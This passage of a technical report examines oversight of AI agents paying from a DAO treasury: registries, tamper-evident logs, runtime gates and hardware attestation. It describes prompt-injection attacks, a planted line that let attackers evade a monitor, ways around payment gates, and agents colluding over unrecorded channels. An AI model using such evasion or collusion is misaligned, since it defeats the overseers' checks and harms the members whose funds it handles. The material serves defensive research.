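Restricting values to between 0 and 100 would prevent that attack, but not slower ones. An agent with *n* reviews averaging *m* would then need *n*(*τ* − *m*)/(100 − *τ*) perfect scores, rounded up, to raise its average to *τ*. For example, an agent with ten reviews averaging 80 would need ten more, all of 100, to reach 90. Most agents have so few reviews that the median agent needs only one perfect score. Using the median score instead of the average would better resist extreme values, but fake reviewers could still outnumber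 genuine ones. Rated agents on Base have 4.3 reviews on average, and five more would cost just over a cent.

Some reviewers on Base entered revenue figures in the thousands in the field that others used for ratings. Quicknode (2026), which runs an explorer for these registries, calculates its own score using only values between 0 and 100 with suitable tags. That deals with the mixed scales but not with Sybil identities. On all three chains, at least 98.7% of reviews cite neither a payment nor a task, so they don't show whether the reviewer ever used the agent.

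Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring evidence of a real transaction and limiting the influence of each funding source, among other changes, but they have not tested these measures. An attacker who knew about the limit could probably get around it by funding each wallet from a separate source. Requiring a payment would be harder to get around, though an operator could pay its own agent through another account and recover most of the money.

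The registries have since grown, but the problem remains. Shen and colleagues counted 324,450 registrations and 29,626 reviews on BNB Smart Chain by 1 September 2026. If the two studies' counts are comparable, registrations rose by more than 230,000 while reviews rose by fewer than 200. Across 16 chains, 21,872 addresses had submitted 505,567 reviews. A single address wrote every review on the Gnosis chain.

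Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry in use on the three main networks. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) stated in April that the registry ran only on test networks while a working group finished the procedure for attestations. Shen and colleagues' September survey measured only the identity and reputation registries, which it described as the two with on-chain activity.

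Several groups are trying to fill the gap. Nillion (2026) says it has launched a validation service for ERC-8004 on its own network. In another post in the forum thread *ERC-8004*, a development team reports a test request with a 24-hour challenge period. *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) defines a further standard for verifying registered agents. It covers an agent's token, media content, contract code, web application and wallet, but not its language model.

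For now, the treasury DAO could use the identity registry as an address book. It should probably ignore reputation scores unless they come only from reviewers it already knows.

### A log that reveals tampering

A registry shows who an agent claims to be. To find out what it did, an auditor needs a trace, the ordered record of what the agent received, did and returned. Any monitor that checks the agent's behaviour depends on the trace as well. The operator usually keeps it and could edit it after a complaint. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable, using the hashes and Merkle trees introduced earlier:

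1. **Record.** The agent's software writes an entry for each event, such as an offer, a tool call or a payment. Each entry includes the time, the rule version and a random number.
2. **Hash.** The software hashes each entry. For entries *r*₁ to *r*₈, this gives *h*₁ to *h*₈.
3. **Merkle root.** It hashes neighbouring pairs, so that *h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), then hashes the results in pairs until one root remains.
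4. **Publication.** The operator signs the root and writes it to the blockchain, along with the number of entries.
5. **Inclusion check.** Months later, an auditor asks for the third entry. The operator supplies *r*₃ and three hashes: *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. The auditor hashes *r*₃, combines the result with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, combines *h*₁₂ with that to get *h*₁₂₃₄, and combines that with *h*₅₆₇₈. The final hash should equal the published root.

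If the operator has changed even one digit of the amount in *r*₃, the final hash will not match the root. The operator cannot replace the root, because the blockchain keeps the original.

Publishing roots should be cheap. A root contains less data than a review, so the review prices above give a rough upper estimate. Publishing one root an hour on Ethereum at $0.055 each would cost about $1.32 a day, however many entries each root covers. This could change with fees.

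The operator can still rewrite entries until the next root is published. If roots are published every hour on the hour, an operator who notices a bad payment at 2:10 has 50 minutes to invent a justification. The DAO could prevent this for payments by requiring each payment order to contain the hash of its supporting entry. The agent would then have to commit to its stated reasons before the money moved.

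A published hash also does not preserve the entry, so an operator could withhold it and claim that a disk failed. The ERC-8004 registries have the same limitation, since nobody can delete their hashes and links, but the linked files can disappear. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), the first draft of the standard, lists as a possible future addition incentives to keep such files available. A DAO could require operators to store copies with independent custodians, or treat a missing entry as a breach.

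### Missing entries and false ones

An inclusion check cannot reveal entries that the operator left out of the record. For example, an agent might buy a report from its operator's own firm for 9,000 tokens after a rival offered one for 7,000. If the operator deletes the rival's offer before building the hash tree, every remaining entry will pass the check. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the operator can number them after the deletion.

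Payments are easier to account for than offers. Ethereum numbers the transactions from each ordinary account consecutively, so an auditor who knows the agent's account can list every transaction it sent and look for a matching log entry for each. To check offers, she needs a record from the suppliers, who could send their offers to an inbox that the DAO controls or publish hashes of them. If an offer appears in a supplier's record but not in the agent's, the agent left it out. This works only if the supplier takes part. The payment check misses transactions from a second account that the auditor doesn't know about.

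Agents may also communicate through channels that nobody intended to record. If a treasury agent arranged a price with a supplier's agent on an outside message board, its official trace would show only an ordinary purchase. The DAO could require all of an agent's traffic to pass through a recording gateway, but it would still need evidence that the agent had no other connection.

Even a complete log can contain false statements. Hashing the sentence "the supplier delivered the report on Tuesday" makes later changes to the wording detectable, but it doesn't show that the report arrived. Similarly, a proof of payment shows that money moved, but not that anyone received a service. The same difficulty arises when smart contracts rely on reports from an oracle, where it is known as the oracle problem.

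For the disputed purchase, an oracle could fetch the rival's price from its website and sign the result. That would be reasonable evidence that the site showed 7,000 tokens, but not that the rival had the report ready or that the two reports were of similar quality. Taking the median of five oracles' answers protects against one or two dishonest oracles, but not if all five read the same outdated page or if three of them are Sybil identities of one party.

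Designers sometimes choose to do without an oracle. In their draft, De Rossi and colleagues had each agent register a web domain. They left users to check that the domain belonged to the agent, specifically to avoid involving an oracle network. This keeps the registry simple, but a user who skips the check may trust a false owner.

### How much to record

Clause D calls for a full log, including the rejected offers, the agent's instructions and the information it had about each supplier. ETHOS would have put this kind of material on the blockchain, where anyone could look for patterns. But publishing it there would have shown suppliers' confidential prices to their competitors and exposed contributors' personal details and instructions that an operator may regard as a trade secret, with no way to remove any of it later.

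Publishing only the Merkle root avoids most of this. The operator keeps the entries private and shows an auditor only the ones she needs, with hashes that reveal almost nothing about the rest. The random number in each entry stops a rival from working out a price by hashing every likely figure.

Secrecy makes breaches harder to notice, however. A supplier that lost a sale to the operator's own firm may never learn that its offer was cheaper, so it has no reason to complain. Auditors who open the log only after a complaint will miss such cases, so they should also inspect a random sample of purchases. Somebody outside the operator's company will then regularly see confidential material.

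The DAO can limit how much any one person sees. The operator could encrypt each entry and store it with custodians, splitting the key so that any three of five panel members can open it together. Two members could then learn nothing on their own, and the operator couldn't delete the custodians' copies, but three members acting together could still read everything. For some questions, a zero-knowledge proof could show that entries satisfy a condition without revealing them. It could confirm, for example, that a total stayed below a limit, but not whether a more expensive report was worth the money.

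Publishing the payments and roots while keeping the offers and instructions encrypted is probably the best compromise for the treasury. It also lets custodians delete personal data once nobody needs it, since only the hash is permanent. The DAO would have to set a retention period that allows for disputes. If members have six months to challenge a payment and the custodians delete offers after three, many challenges under clause D will fail for lack of evidence.

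## Checking actions before they take effect

A good record can show in June that an agent overpaid a supplier in March, but by then the supplier has the money. A gate checks each payment while it is still only a request. When an agent asks to pay 12,000 tokens, the check runs like this:

1. The agent submits a payment order. The gate holds it, so no money has moved.
2. The gate selects the rules that apply to payments, in the version now in force.
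3. It collects the facts that those rules need, here the amount and the recipient's earlier payments.
4. It evaluates the rules. Since 12,000 is more than 10,000, the payment fails clause A.
5. It executes the payment, refuses it or refers it to a person. Here it refuses.

The facts used to check an action have to come from a source the agent cannot modify. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that treats every tool call as untrusted and reads the relevant facts directly from the live database, so an agent cannot satisfy a rule about customer approval by claiming that the customer approved.

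*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing such checks. One of its rules makes an agent pause before a bank transfer and ask its user to confirm if the recipient is not a verified family member. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have a language model re-examine the plan. The last option is probably the weakest, because it leaves the decision to the same kind of system that the rule is meant to check.

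In AgentSpec, an action that matches no rule goes ahead. LeanGuard has the opposite default:

allow = (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no check failed with an error)

Suppose a treasury agent tries to lend tokens instead of paying them out, and nobody anticipated this. AgentSpec would allow the loan, while LeanGuard would block it because it has no permit.

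### Contract, wallet or software

The DAO could put its check in three places. One is the treasury's smart contract, where every participant's computer runs the check, so no operator can skip it. Only people who can upgrade the contract can remove the check, which may mean all the members by vote or a few key holders. The contract can use only amounts, addresses, payment history and whatever an oracle reports.

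A wallet that is a smart contract can also enforce limits. It might accept the agent's key only for payments of up to 10,000 tokens to listed recipients, and only until the end of the month. The agent cannot exceed these permissions, but the wallet's owner can change them. If the operator owns the wallet, the limits protect the operator from its agent but do little for the DAO. If the DAO owns it, the limits work much like a check in the treasury contract, except that each wallet can check only its own payments.

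Software around the agent has access to the most information, including offers, instructions and messages. It is also the easiest to bypass, because the operator can edit it, switch it off or send a payment from another program. AgentSpec, LeanGuard and the other systems in this section are software gates of this kind, and their test results rest on the assumption that the operator wants the gate to work.

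### Six payments of 9,000

Suppose agents pay one supplier 9,000 tokens at noon every day from Monday to Saturday. Every payment is below 10,000, so a gate that checked each one separately would approve all six. The supplier's total reaches 45,000 on Friday. Saturday's payment would raise it to 54,000, so Clause B requires the gate to refuse it.

The gate must store the time and amount of each recent payment so that it can subtract each one from the total when it leaves the window. Monday's 9,000 leaves the window at noon the following Monday. The total then falls to 36,000, and the supplier can receive another 9,000.

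Even a gate with a complete record of past payments can approve too much when requests arrive together. On Friday, with the total at 36,000, two agents might each request 9,000 at the same moment. If the gate evaluates both requests before either payment goes through, it calculates a total of 45,000 for each and approves both, although together they bring the total to 54,000. A smart contract avoids this because the blockchain puts the payments in order, so the second check uses the updated total. LeanGuard deals with a similar problem by recording an approved call before the tool runs, so an agent cannot repeat a one-off operation while its outcome is unknown. A software gate for the treasury could count a payment as soon as it approves it, and subtract the amount if the payment fails. Gates run by different operators would have to share those records.

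If the members allow partial payments, the gate could also offer to pay the 5,000 that remains under the cap. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for this kind of correction and proves that the policy allows it. It found a correction for 88 of the 252 recorded refusals caused by an unacceptable value, in a median of two milliseconds. Their live gate doesn't use the program yet.

### Rules about time

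Runtime verification is the general method for checking such rules. Someone writes the rule in a formal logic, and a program called a monitor reads events as they occur and reports any violation. These logics add expressions about time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". LeanGuard has three that look backwards: *previous* (true at the last relevant event), *once* (true at some earlier point) and *since* (true continuously from some earlier event). The rule "no payment without prior approval" becomes:

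for every payment *p*: pay(*p*) → once approved(*p*)

This rule requires only yes-or-no facts, but clause B requires addition. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that plain logic about the past cannot aggregate numbers. It recommends richer languages, such as metric first-order logic with aggregation. "Metric" means that a rule can specify a length of time, and "first-order" means that it can refer to every recipient without naming each one. Clause B then says that for every recipient *r* and time *t*:

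Σ { amount(*q*) : recipient(*q*) = *r* and *t* − 7 days < time(*q*) ≤ *t* } ≤ 50,000

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule with MonPoly, an existing monitor. The rule allowed no more than two uses of a device within six hours. Their log contained uses at hours 0, 2, 5, 30, 33 and 40, and MonPoly flagged only the one at hour 5. They wrote the log themselves, so the test shows that MonPoly's language can express the rule, but not how well the monitoring works in practice. A treasury monitor would add up the amounts sent to each recipient instead of counting uses of each device.

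### Replaying recorded attacks

For most of that study, Kekatos and colleagues fed a monitor attacks that other researchers had recorded, without running any agents themselves. Some came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent working on a legitimate task reads planted instructions, such as an email telling it to pay an attacker. Others came from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks, each a chain of tool calls that look harmless individually.

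The study used five general rules, which required prior approval for deleting things, disabling protections, making payments, sending data out and controlling devices. In recordings of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks (70.1%). They flagged 347 of the STAC attacks (71.8%). Two other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number of STAC attacks, so software faults probably don't explain the misses.

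The rules also fired on 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). On banking tasks, they fired on 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, so a treasury gate with these rules would hold up most ordinary payments. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for selecting cases for human review but not for blocking actions.

They blame the recordings more than the logic. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, because the user sends one message at the start and cannot respond to a proposal. Every payment therefore violates the rule "no payment without approval", and a list of keywords would work equally well. In τ-bench, a benchmark where a simulated customer stays in the conversation, 52.5% of 1,980 recordings contain permission before the agent changes anything. None of the attack collections they examined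 records real times, so nobody could use them to test clause B.

More information improved the results. For banking, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the approval rule with one that fires only when the payee does not appear in earlier account data. The new rule fired on 24.0% of harmless runs, down from 44.0%, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, but recordings from other models showed the same improvement.

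An attacker can exploit the new rule by writing into the record that the monitor reads. One planted line, formatted like account data, made the attacker look like a known payee in 94% of the 403 runs the monitor had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then had the monitor accept a payee only if the name came from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. This reduced the evasion rate to zero without changing detection or false alarms. The fix would not help against someone who controls the lookup tool. The treasury's gate should therefore take its list of known suppliers from the DAO's own registry, never from invoices the agent has read.

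Timing was less of a problem. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call. A gate would have been in time to block the call in both cases. But a replay cannot show what an agent would do after a refusal, and the agent might try another way to get the same result.

### Making the agent choose again

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested live agents with Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of actions, such as "identify the customer before opening an order". It works while the language model is still writing its tool call. Once the call is complete, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, to check whether the agent could still comply from there. If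 not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. With commercial models that do not provide their word-by-word probabilities, it has to resubmit the whole prompt.

Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, DynaGuard and no guard. DynaGuard is a second language model that judges the agent's output against a policy written in English. The table shows the results on τ-bench for Qwen3-32B, an open model. The first two columns cover 115 retail tasks, and the times are averages for retail and airline tasks.

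| | Followed the policy | Followed it and completed the task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 480 s |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 409 s |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 494 s |
| No guard | 37.7% | 25.5% | 333 s |

The perfect score is unsurprising, because Agent-C is designed never to release a call that breaks the encoded rules. If somebody encoded a rule wrongly, Agent-C would enforce the mistake just as reliably. The second column is more informative, although it gives no credit for a task completed in breach of policy, which favours any system that guarantees compliance. Agent-C still scored lower than AgentSpec on the airline tasks with the same model, at 35.8% against 38.7%.

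More capable models gained less from Agent-C. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in 2025, compliance in retail rose from 93.0% to 100%, and compliant completion from 76.5% to 80.5%. The difference was larger when the simulated customer was trying to cheat. Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of 17 such retail tasks without a guard, and in none with Agent-C.

Agent-C's rules can look up values in a tool's data, so a rule for clause B could read the supplier's weekly total. However, Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes that data, and a dozen operators sharing a treasury would change it throughout the day.

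### VIGIL

An agent can violate a policy by skipping a required step. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software for self-driving cars. The policy required the agent to validate an estimate of the camera's motion before using it. Although no single call looked wrong, the agent used the estimate without validating it, then validated only the final output.

VIGIL checks calls before they run. It is designed for agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts with rules written in English. It converts the agent's calls into a uniform list of events, with the files and values involved. A language model drafts formal rules from the skill's documents, using only terms that appear in that list. A solver then tests whether the pending call would break a rule. If so, VIGIL blocks the call and identifies it as the cause of the violation.

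Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. They compared it with AgentSpec, Progent (which restricts agents to a list of permitted calls), and Claude Opus 4.6 judging each run as a whole.

| | Violations caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 (95.8%) | 8 (10.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 (66.7%) | 5 (6.3%) |
| Progent | 40 (55.6%) | 47 (58.8%) |
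| AgentSpec | 34 (47.2%) | 12 (15.0%) |

AgentSpec did badly here because many of the violations depended on earlier events. On AgentDojo, where a single call is usually enough to identify a violation, Li and colleagues found that AgentSpec caught 96.7% of violations, compared with 99.3% for VIGIL. Wang and colleagues reported that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions in their own tests. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing what kinds of violation each test contained.

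The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common violations are. Nearly half of the runs in VIGIL's test broke a rule. If only one run in a hundred did, and VIGIL's error rates stayed the same, a thousand runs would produce about ten correct alarms and 99 false ones. Violations may be more common than that in practice. When Li and colleagues ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skills, 34 of its 44 alerts were real. VIGIL's six standard rule forms cover the presence, absence and order of events, but none adds up amounts, so another program would have to calculate the totals for clause B.

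### Delay, refusals and missing facts

Most of these gates add little delay. AgentSpec adds milliseconds. VIGIL takes 4.38 seconds per run on average, but 4.05 of those go to drafting rules with the language model and only 0.27 to running the solver. A DAO could avoid most of this delay by translating its rules once, after the vote. Ethereum adds a new batch of transactions only every twelve seconds, so the solver's 0.27 seconds would hardly delay the treasury's transactions.

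A gate can stop most attacks by refusing most actions, including legitimate ones. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five models on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the completion rate for legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The researchers had let the agents read data but not change it, which ruled out most of the useful work.

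When permissions matched the work, the gate reduced task completion only slightly. On the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect, and LeanGuard let none through. Task completion fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the gate only refused calls, and to 70.9% when it also returned the rule that had failed and how to fix the call. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that simple checks can even raise task success by preventing errors that would silently corrupt the data and make the task impossible to finish.

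Some refusals happen because a fact changes between the check and the action. If a supplier's total rises from 18,000 to 27,000 while an agent is preparing a payment of 9,000, a cautious gate might reject the payment as out of date, even though it would still be well within the cap. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) uses paired scenarios to separate changes that invalidate an action from changes that do not, and measures how often guards block harmless actions. The treasury's gate should recalculate the total at the moment of payment instead of refusing whenever the total has changed.

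Sometimes a fact is missing altogether, for example because the service that supplies the totals has failed. The gate can then fail closed, stopping the payment, or fail open, letting it through. LeanGuard fails closed and distinguishes "no" from "unknown". Suppose a rule forbids payments to anyone on a blocklist, and the list doesn't load. A program that treats the missing list as empty finds no match and pays, whereas LeanGuard treats the failed lookup as an error and refuses. VIGIL treats anything absent from its record as not having happened. That is sound when the record is complete, but under clause B a missing payment would make the total too low and let an excessive payment through.

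Failing closed also has risks. An outage would leave every supplier and contributor unpaid, and anyone who wanted to freeze the treasury could attack the service that supplies the totals. A reasonable compromise would be to allow small payments during an outage and refer larger ones to a panel. The members would have to accept that a few recipients might receive slightly more than the weekly cap.

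### Actions that never reach the gate

LeanGuard comes with a mathematical proof that it allows a call only if the policy does. Sankar and colleagues state that the wider guarantee that agents cannot do what the policy forbids requires the gate's facts to match reality and every action with consequences to pass through the gate.

The second condition can fail without bad intent. VIGIL missed one violation because the only action visible to VIGIL was the agent running a script called secure_archive.py. The script created an archive without encrypting it and immediately deleted the original file, although the policy required an integrity check in between.

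The treasury contract has gaps of this kind too. Under Ethereum's usual token standard, a token holder can authorise another address to withdraw up to a set amount. If the treasury once gave an exchange such an allowance, the exchange can take tokens without using the payment function that checks clauses A and B. An emergency withdrawal function would also bypass those checks. Before relying on the gate, somebody has to list every way tokens can leave the treasury, then close each one or add the same checks to it.

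This is feasible for the treasury because the contract holds the tokens and its code is public. It is much harder for software on an operator's server, where the DAO cannot see what other programs are running or which keys they hold. The contract is therefore the best place to check clauses A and B. A software gate can still warn an honest operator's agent before it submits a bad order, but the DAO can rely on the gate only with the kind of evidence clause C requires.

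## Proving which program ran with trusted hardware

Clause C of the treasury rule requires the approved model to run behind the approved guardrail. An operator's own report cannot prove compliance, because the operator could make its server report the approved hashes while running something else.

Trusted hardware, rather than the operator, reports which program ran. It is a processor or cloud feature that runs a program in an isolated area, called an enclave, and signs an attestation identifying that program. Common examples are Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the enclave is isolated even from the server's operating system and its hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers.

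### How attestation works

Suppose an agent wants to pay a supplier 9,000 tokens. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a procedure that would look like this for the treasury:

1. **Measure.** The operator loads the approved program *f* into an enclave. The hardware hashes the program as it loads. This hash is the measurement, *m*.
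2. **Run.** The program receives an input *x*, such as an invoice, and produces an output *r*, the payment order. It can also use a secret *s*, such as the operator's private instructions, so that *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*).
3. **Bind.** The program hashes the input and output together to get *d* = H(*x*, *r*) and hands *d* to the hardware.
4. **Sign.** The hardware signs a document containing *m* and *d*. It uses a key that the operator cannot extract, and certificates link that key to the chip maker or cloud company.
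5. **Verify.** The verifier checks the signature, compares *m* with the measurement of the approved program, then hashes the invoice and the order herself to see whether she gets *d*.

The value *d* is trustworthy only because the program's source code is public, so anyone can check that it binds the real input and output. A dishonest program could get a genuine signature on an invented invoice, but its measurement would not match the approved program's. Someone has to build the approved program from its source and calculate the expected measurement so that the verifier can compare *m* with it.

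An operator might reuse a genuine attestation, showing Monday's again on Thursday to get a second payment for the same invoice. To prevent this, each order should contain a number that the treasury contract accepts only once. The measurement *m* describes the program only as it was when it started, so *m* stays the same if an attacker later exploits a bug in the running program.

### A key that only the approved program can use

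The DAO would do better to make payment impossible without an attestation than to inspect attestations afterwards. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to send confidential AI models to an enclave, and the same method would work here. The program creates a pair of keys inside the enclave and includes the public one in its attestation. The sender checks the measurement, then encrypts the secret with that public key. Only the program in the enclave can decrypt it. If the secret were a key for signing treasury payments, an operator who edited the guardrail would change the measurement and never receive the key.

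However, the DAO cannot take the key back, so the old program keeps it even if the members withdraw their approval. A safer arrangement is to let each program create its own key and have the treasury contract keep a list of the keys it accepts. The DAO can then withdraw approval by deleting a program's key from the list.

### NEAR's Shade Agents

The blockchain project NEAR documented one such design, Shade Agents. According to NEAR's *Agent Contract*, the owner of a smart contract first approves a set of measurements. An agent then starts in an enclave, creates a new key and registers by sending the contract an attestation. The attestation must contain the agent's account name, which is derived from the new key, so nobody can register by copying another agent's attestation. The contract stores the registration with an expiry time.

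Whenever the agent requests a restricted action, the contract checks that the registration has not expired and that the agent's measurements are still approved. If either check fails, the contract removes the agent and refuses the request. The agent never holds the key to the funds. It sends the contract a signature request, and a separate service that divides control of the key among several parties supplies the signature.

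NEAR's *Terminology* lists six measurements, which cover the enclave's initial setup, its virtual hardware, the kernel (the core of the operating system), the system image, the key provider and the application's configuration. A configuration file can refer to a program by a label such as "latest", which can later point to a different program while the file and its hash stay the same. A DAO could then have correct measurements on record without knowing which programs its agents were running. NEAR's *Security Considerations* therefore tells developers to refer to programs by hash.

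When the members approve an update, the owner adds the new measurements, gives operators perhaps a week to switch, then removes the old ones. Both versions are valid during that week, so if the update closes a loophole, agents can keep using it until the week ends. Removing the old measurements immediately would avoid this, but every agent that had not yet switched would stop paying suppliers.

Changing a single character of the program changes its measurement, so even minor fixes need approval. The DAO can reduce the number of approvals by storing the limits from clauses A and B in the treasury contract. The members could then lower the payment limit without approving a new program.

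In NEAR's reference version, the contract's owner can replace both its code and the approved measurements, so NEAR recommends that the owner be a wallet that needs several people's signatures. Clause C would then depend on those people, unless the DAO made its own voting contract the owner. Developers also have to delete any access keys left over from setup, because whoever holds one could withdraw the funds. They should also remove the testing mode, which accepts listed accounts without attestation.

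NEAR's tutorial *Verifiable AI DAO* gives an example similar to the treasury. In it, an attested agent votes on a DAO's proposals according to a written manifesto. The contract pauses until the agent responds. The agent also returns a hash of the proposal, so the contract can check that the agent judged the right text.

The Shade Agent software is a poor foundation for a real treasury. In February, Hassall (2026) warned in *Shade Agent Framework 2.0* that the previous version, which approved agents by the hash of a single program image, had "known critical vulnerabilities". The new documentation says nobody has formally audited the framework yet. NEAR stopped maintaining it less than two months after the release. NEAR's *Shade Agents (deprecated)* says the code remains open source, but teams who use it after 19 April 2026 should expect to fix problems themselves.

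### Proof-of-Guardrail

Shade Agents has no published measurements of delay or cost. Jin and colleagues, at the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, did measure their system, Proof-of-Guardrail. They ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate tools and answer messages on chat platforms, in an Amazon Nitro enclave. The enclave contained a public wrapper program with the guardrail built in. The wrapper was the agent's only route to a language model, so the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs all passed through the guardrail. The hardware measured the wrapper before the developer's own agent, with its private instructions, was loaded as the secret *s*.

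The experiments used two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, was tested on ToxicChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Loki picks out factual claims and checks them by searching the web.

To test the attestation, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the agent's response in another 100. Verification detected the change every time. Any such change should alter a hash or invalidate the signature, so the result mainly shows that they had built the system correctly. They did not try to get harmful content past an intact guardrail in these trials.

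The enclave made everything somewhat slower:

| | In the enclave | Ordinary server | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 29.7% |
| Agent's response (ToxicChat) | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 27.8% |
| Agent's response (factual questions) | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 24.8% |

Jin and colleagues report an average overhead of 34%, although the plain average of these four rows is 30%. Producing an attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and verifying one took 5 milliseconds. These delays would be too small to matter when paying a supplier's invoice.

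The server for the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small server that can run OpenClaw without an enclave. Over 30 days, the two cost about $138 and $7.50. The enclave needs the larger server mainly because its whole operating system and all its software have to fit in memory. An operator who already rents a large server would pay much less extra.

### A valid proof of a poor guardrail

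Jin and colleagues also reported how accurate the guardrails were. On unsafe content, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.54. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.56

A perfect guardrail would score 1. With these figures, for every 100 unsafe messages, the guardrail catches 54, lets 46 through, and also flags about 38 safe ones. The hardware would issue a valid attestation for each of the 46 missed messages, because the approved guardrail did run and did pass them. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise their proof as a proof of safety.

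A guardrail that only compares amounts with 10,000 would make far fewer mistakes. A guardrail for clause D would make more, because it would have to judge whether a purchase was favouritism.

A dishonest operator also has an advantage over an ordinary user. The guardrail has to be public for the proof to work, so the operator can run a private copy and try different wordings until one gets through. The agent might also interfere with the guardrail directly, since both run in the same enclave and the hardware does not measure the agent. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only text prompts after the measurement, not code that could run commands.

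### What the attestation left out

In the ToxicChat test, the agent called GPT-5.1 and the wrapper called Llama Guard 3 through outside services, so neither model ran inside the enclave. The measurement covers the code that sends the requests, including which service it contacts. The wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine service, but not which model the provider runs. If the provider switched to a cheaper model under the same name, every measurement would still match.

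This is a serious gap for both parts of clause C. The attestation doesn't show that the approved model ran. It shows that the guardrail's code ran, but not which model made the guardrail's decisions. Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust outside services.

The attestation also leaves out the operator's instructions. An operator could tell its agent to prefer a certain supplier whenever prices are close, and the attestation would look the same. The DAO could require a hash of the instructions in every attestation. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a similar check, which compares the model, the tools and a hash of the standing instructions with approved versions and refuses to start the agent if any differs. However, this was a simulation in which one process both took the measurements and checked them, with no signed reports, so it is not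 evidence that the check would stop a dishonest operator. The system also doesn't repeat the check for agents that a request reaches later. If a treasury agent passes its price comparison to another company's agent, nobody has verified that second agent.

In the OpenClaw version of Proof-of-Guardrail, the attestation covered the response but not the input. If the response was "approved", the operator could present it alongside any invoice. A treasury order would therefore need to include the recipient, the amount and a hash of the invoice. The OpenClaw agent also produced attestations only when a user asked or when the agent judged the question important enough. The treasury would need an attestation for every payment order.

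### Putting the model in the enclave

If the approved model is one that anybody can download, the operator can run it inside the enclave and have the hardware measure it. Schnabl and colleagues built a system that does this and also attaches the model's test results:

1. The provider can first have an enclave compress the model. An attestation links the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller version.
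2. An enclave runs the auditor's tests on the model. It publishes an attestation that ties the hashes of the model, the test program and the test data to the score.
3. When somebody uses the model, each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the audited model and its score.

The provider and the auditor never see each other's files. For the treasury, this would let the members approve any model that reached a certain score on an agreed test, instead of voting on every new file.

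Their 2025 prototype was slow and expensive because Nitro enclaves had no access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run language models. With a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without an enclave, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU. In the enclave, a 300-token explanation of a payment would take nearly three minutes. Compression also made the model less accurate. It answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in support for enclaves could cut the extra cost to about five times that of ordinary use.

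Companies that keep their models secret would have to run them in trusted hardware themselves and publish the attestations, or offer some other evidence, such as a cryptographic proof. Until they do, a DAO that approves such a model is relying on the company's word that the approved model is the one that ran.

Another option is to attest to what the agent did. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system for agents on supercomputers that attests whether an agent's observed actions stayed within limits derived from its authorised job. In the treasury, a measured monitor could sign a statement that an agent's spending stayed under the caps. This would be most useful for payments outside the treasury contract.

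### Whom the verifier must trust

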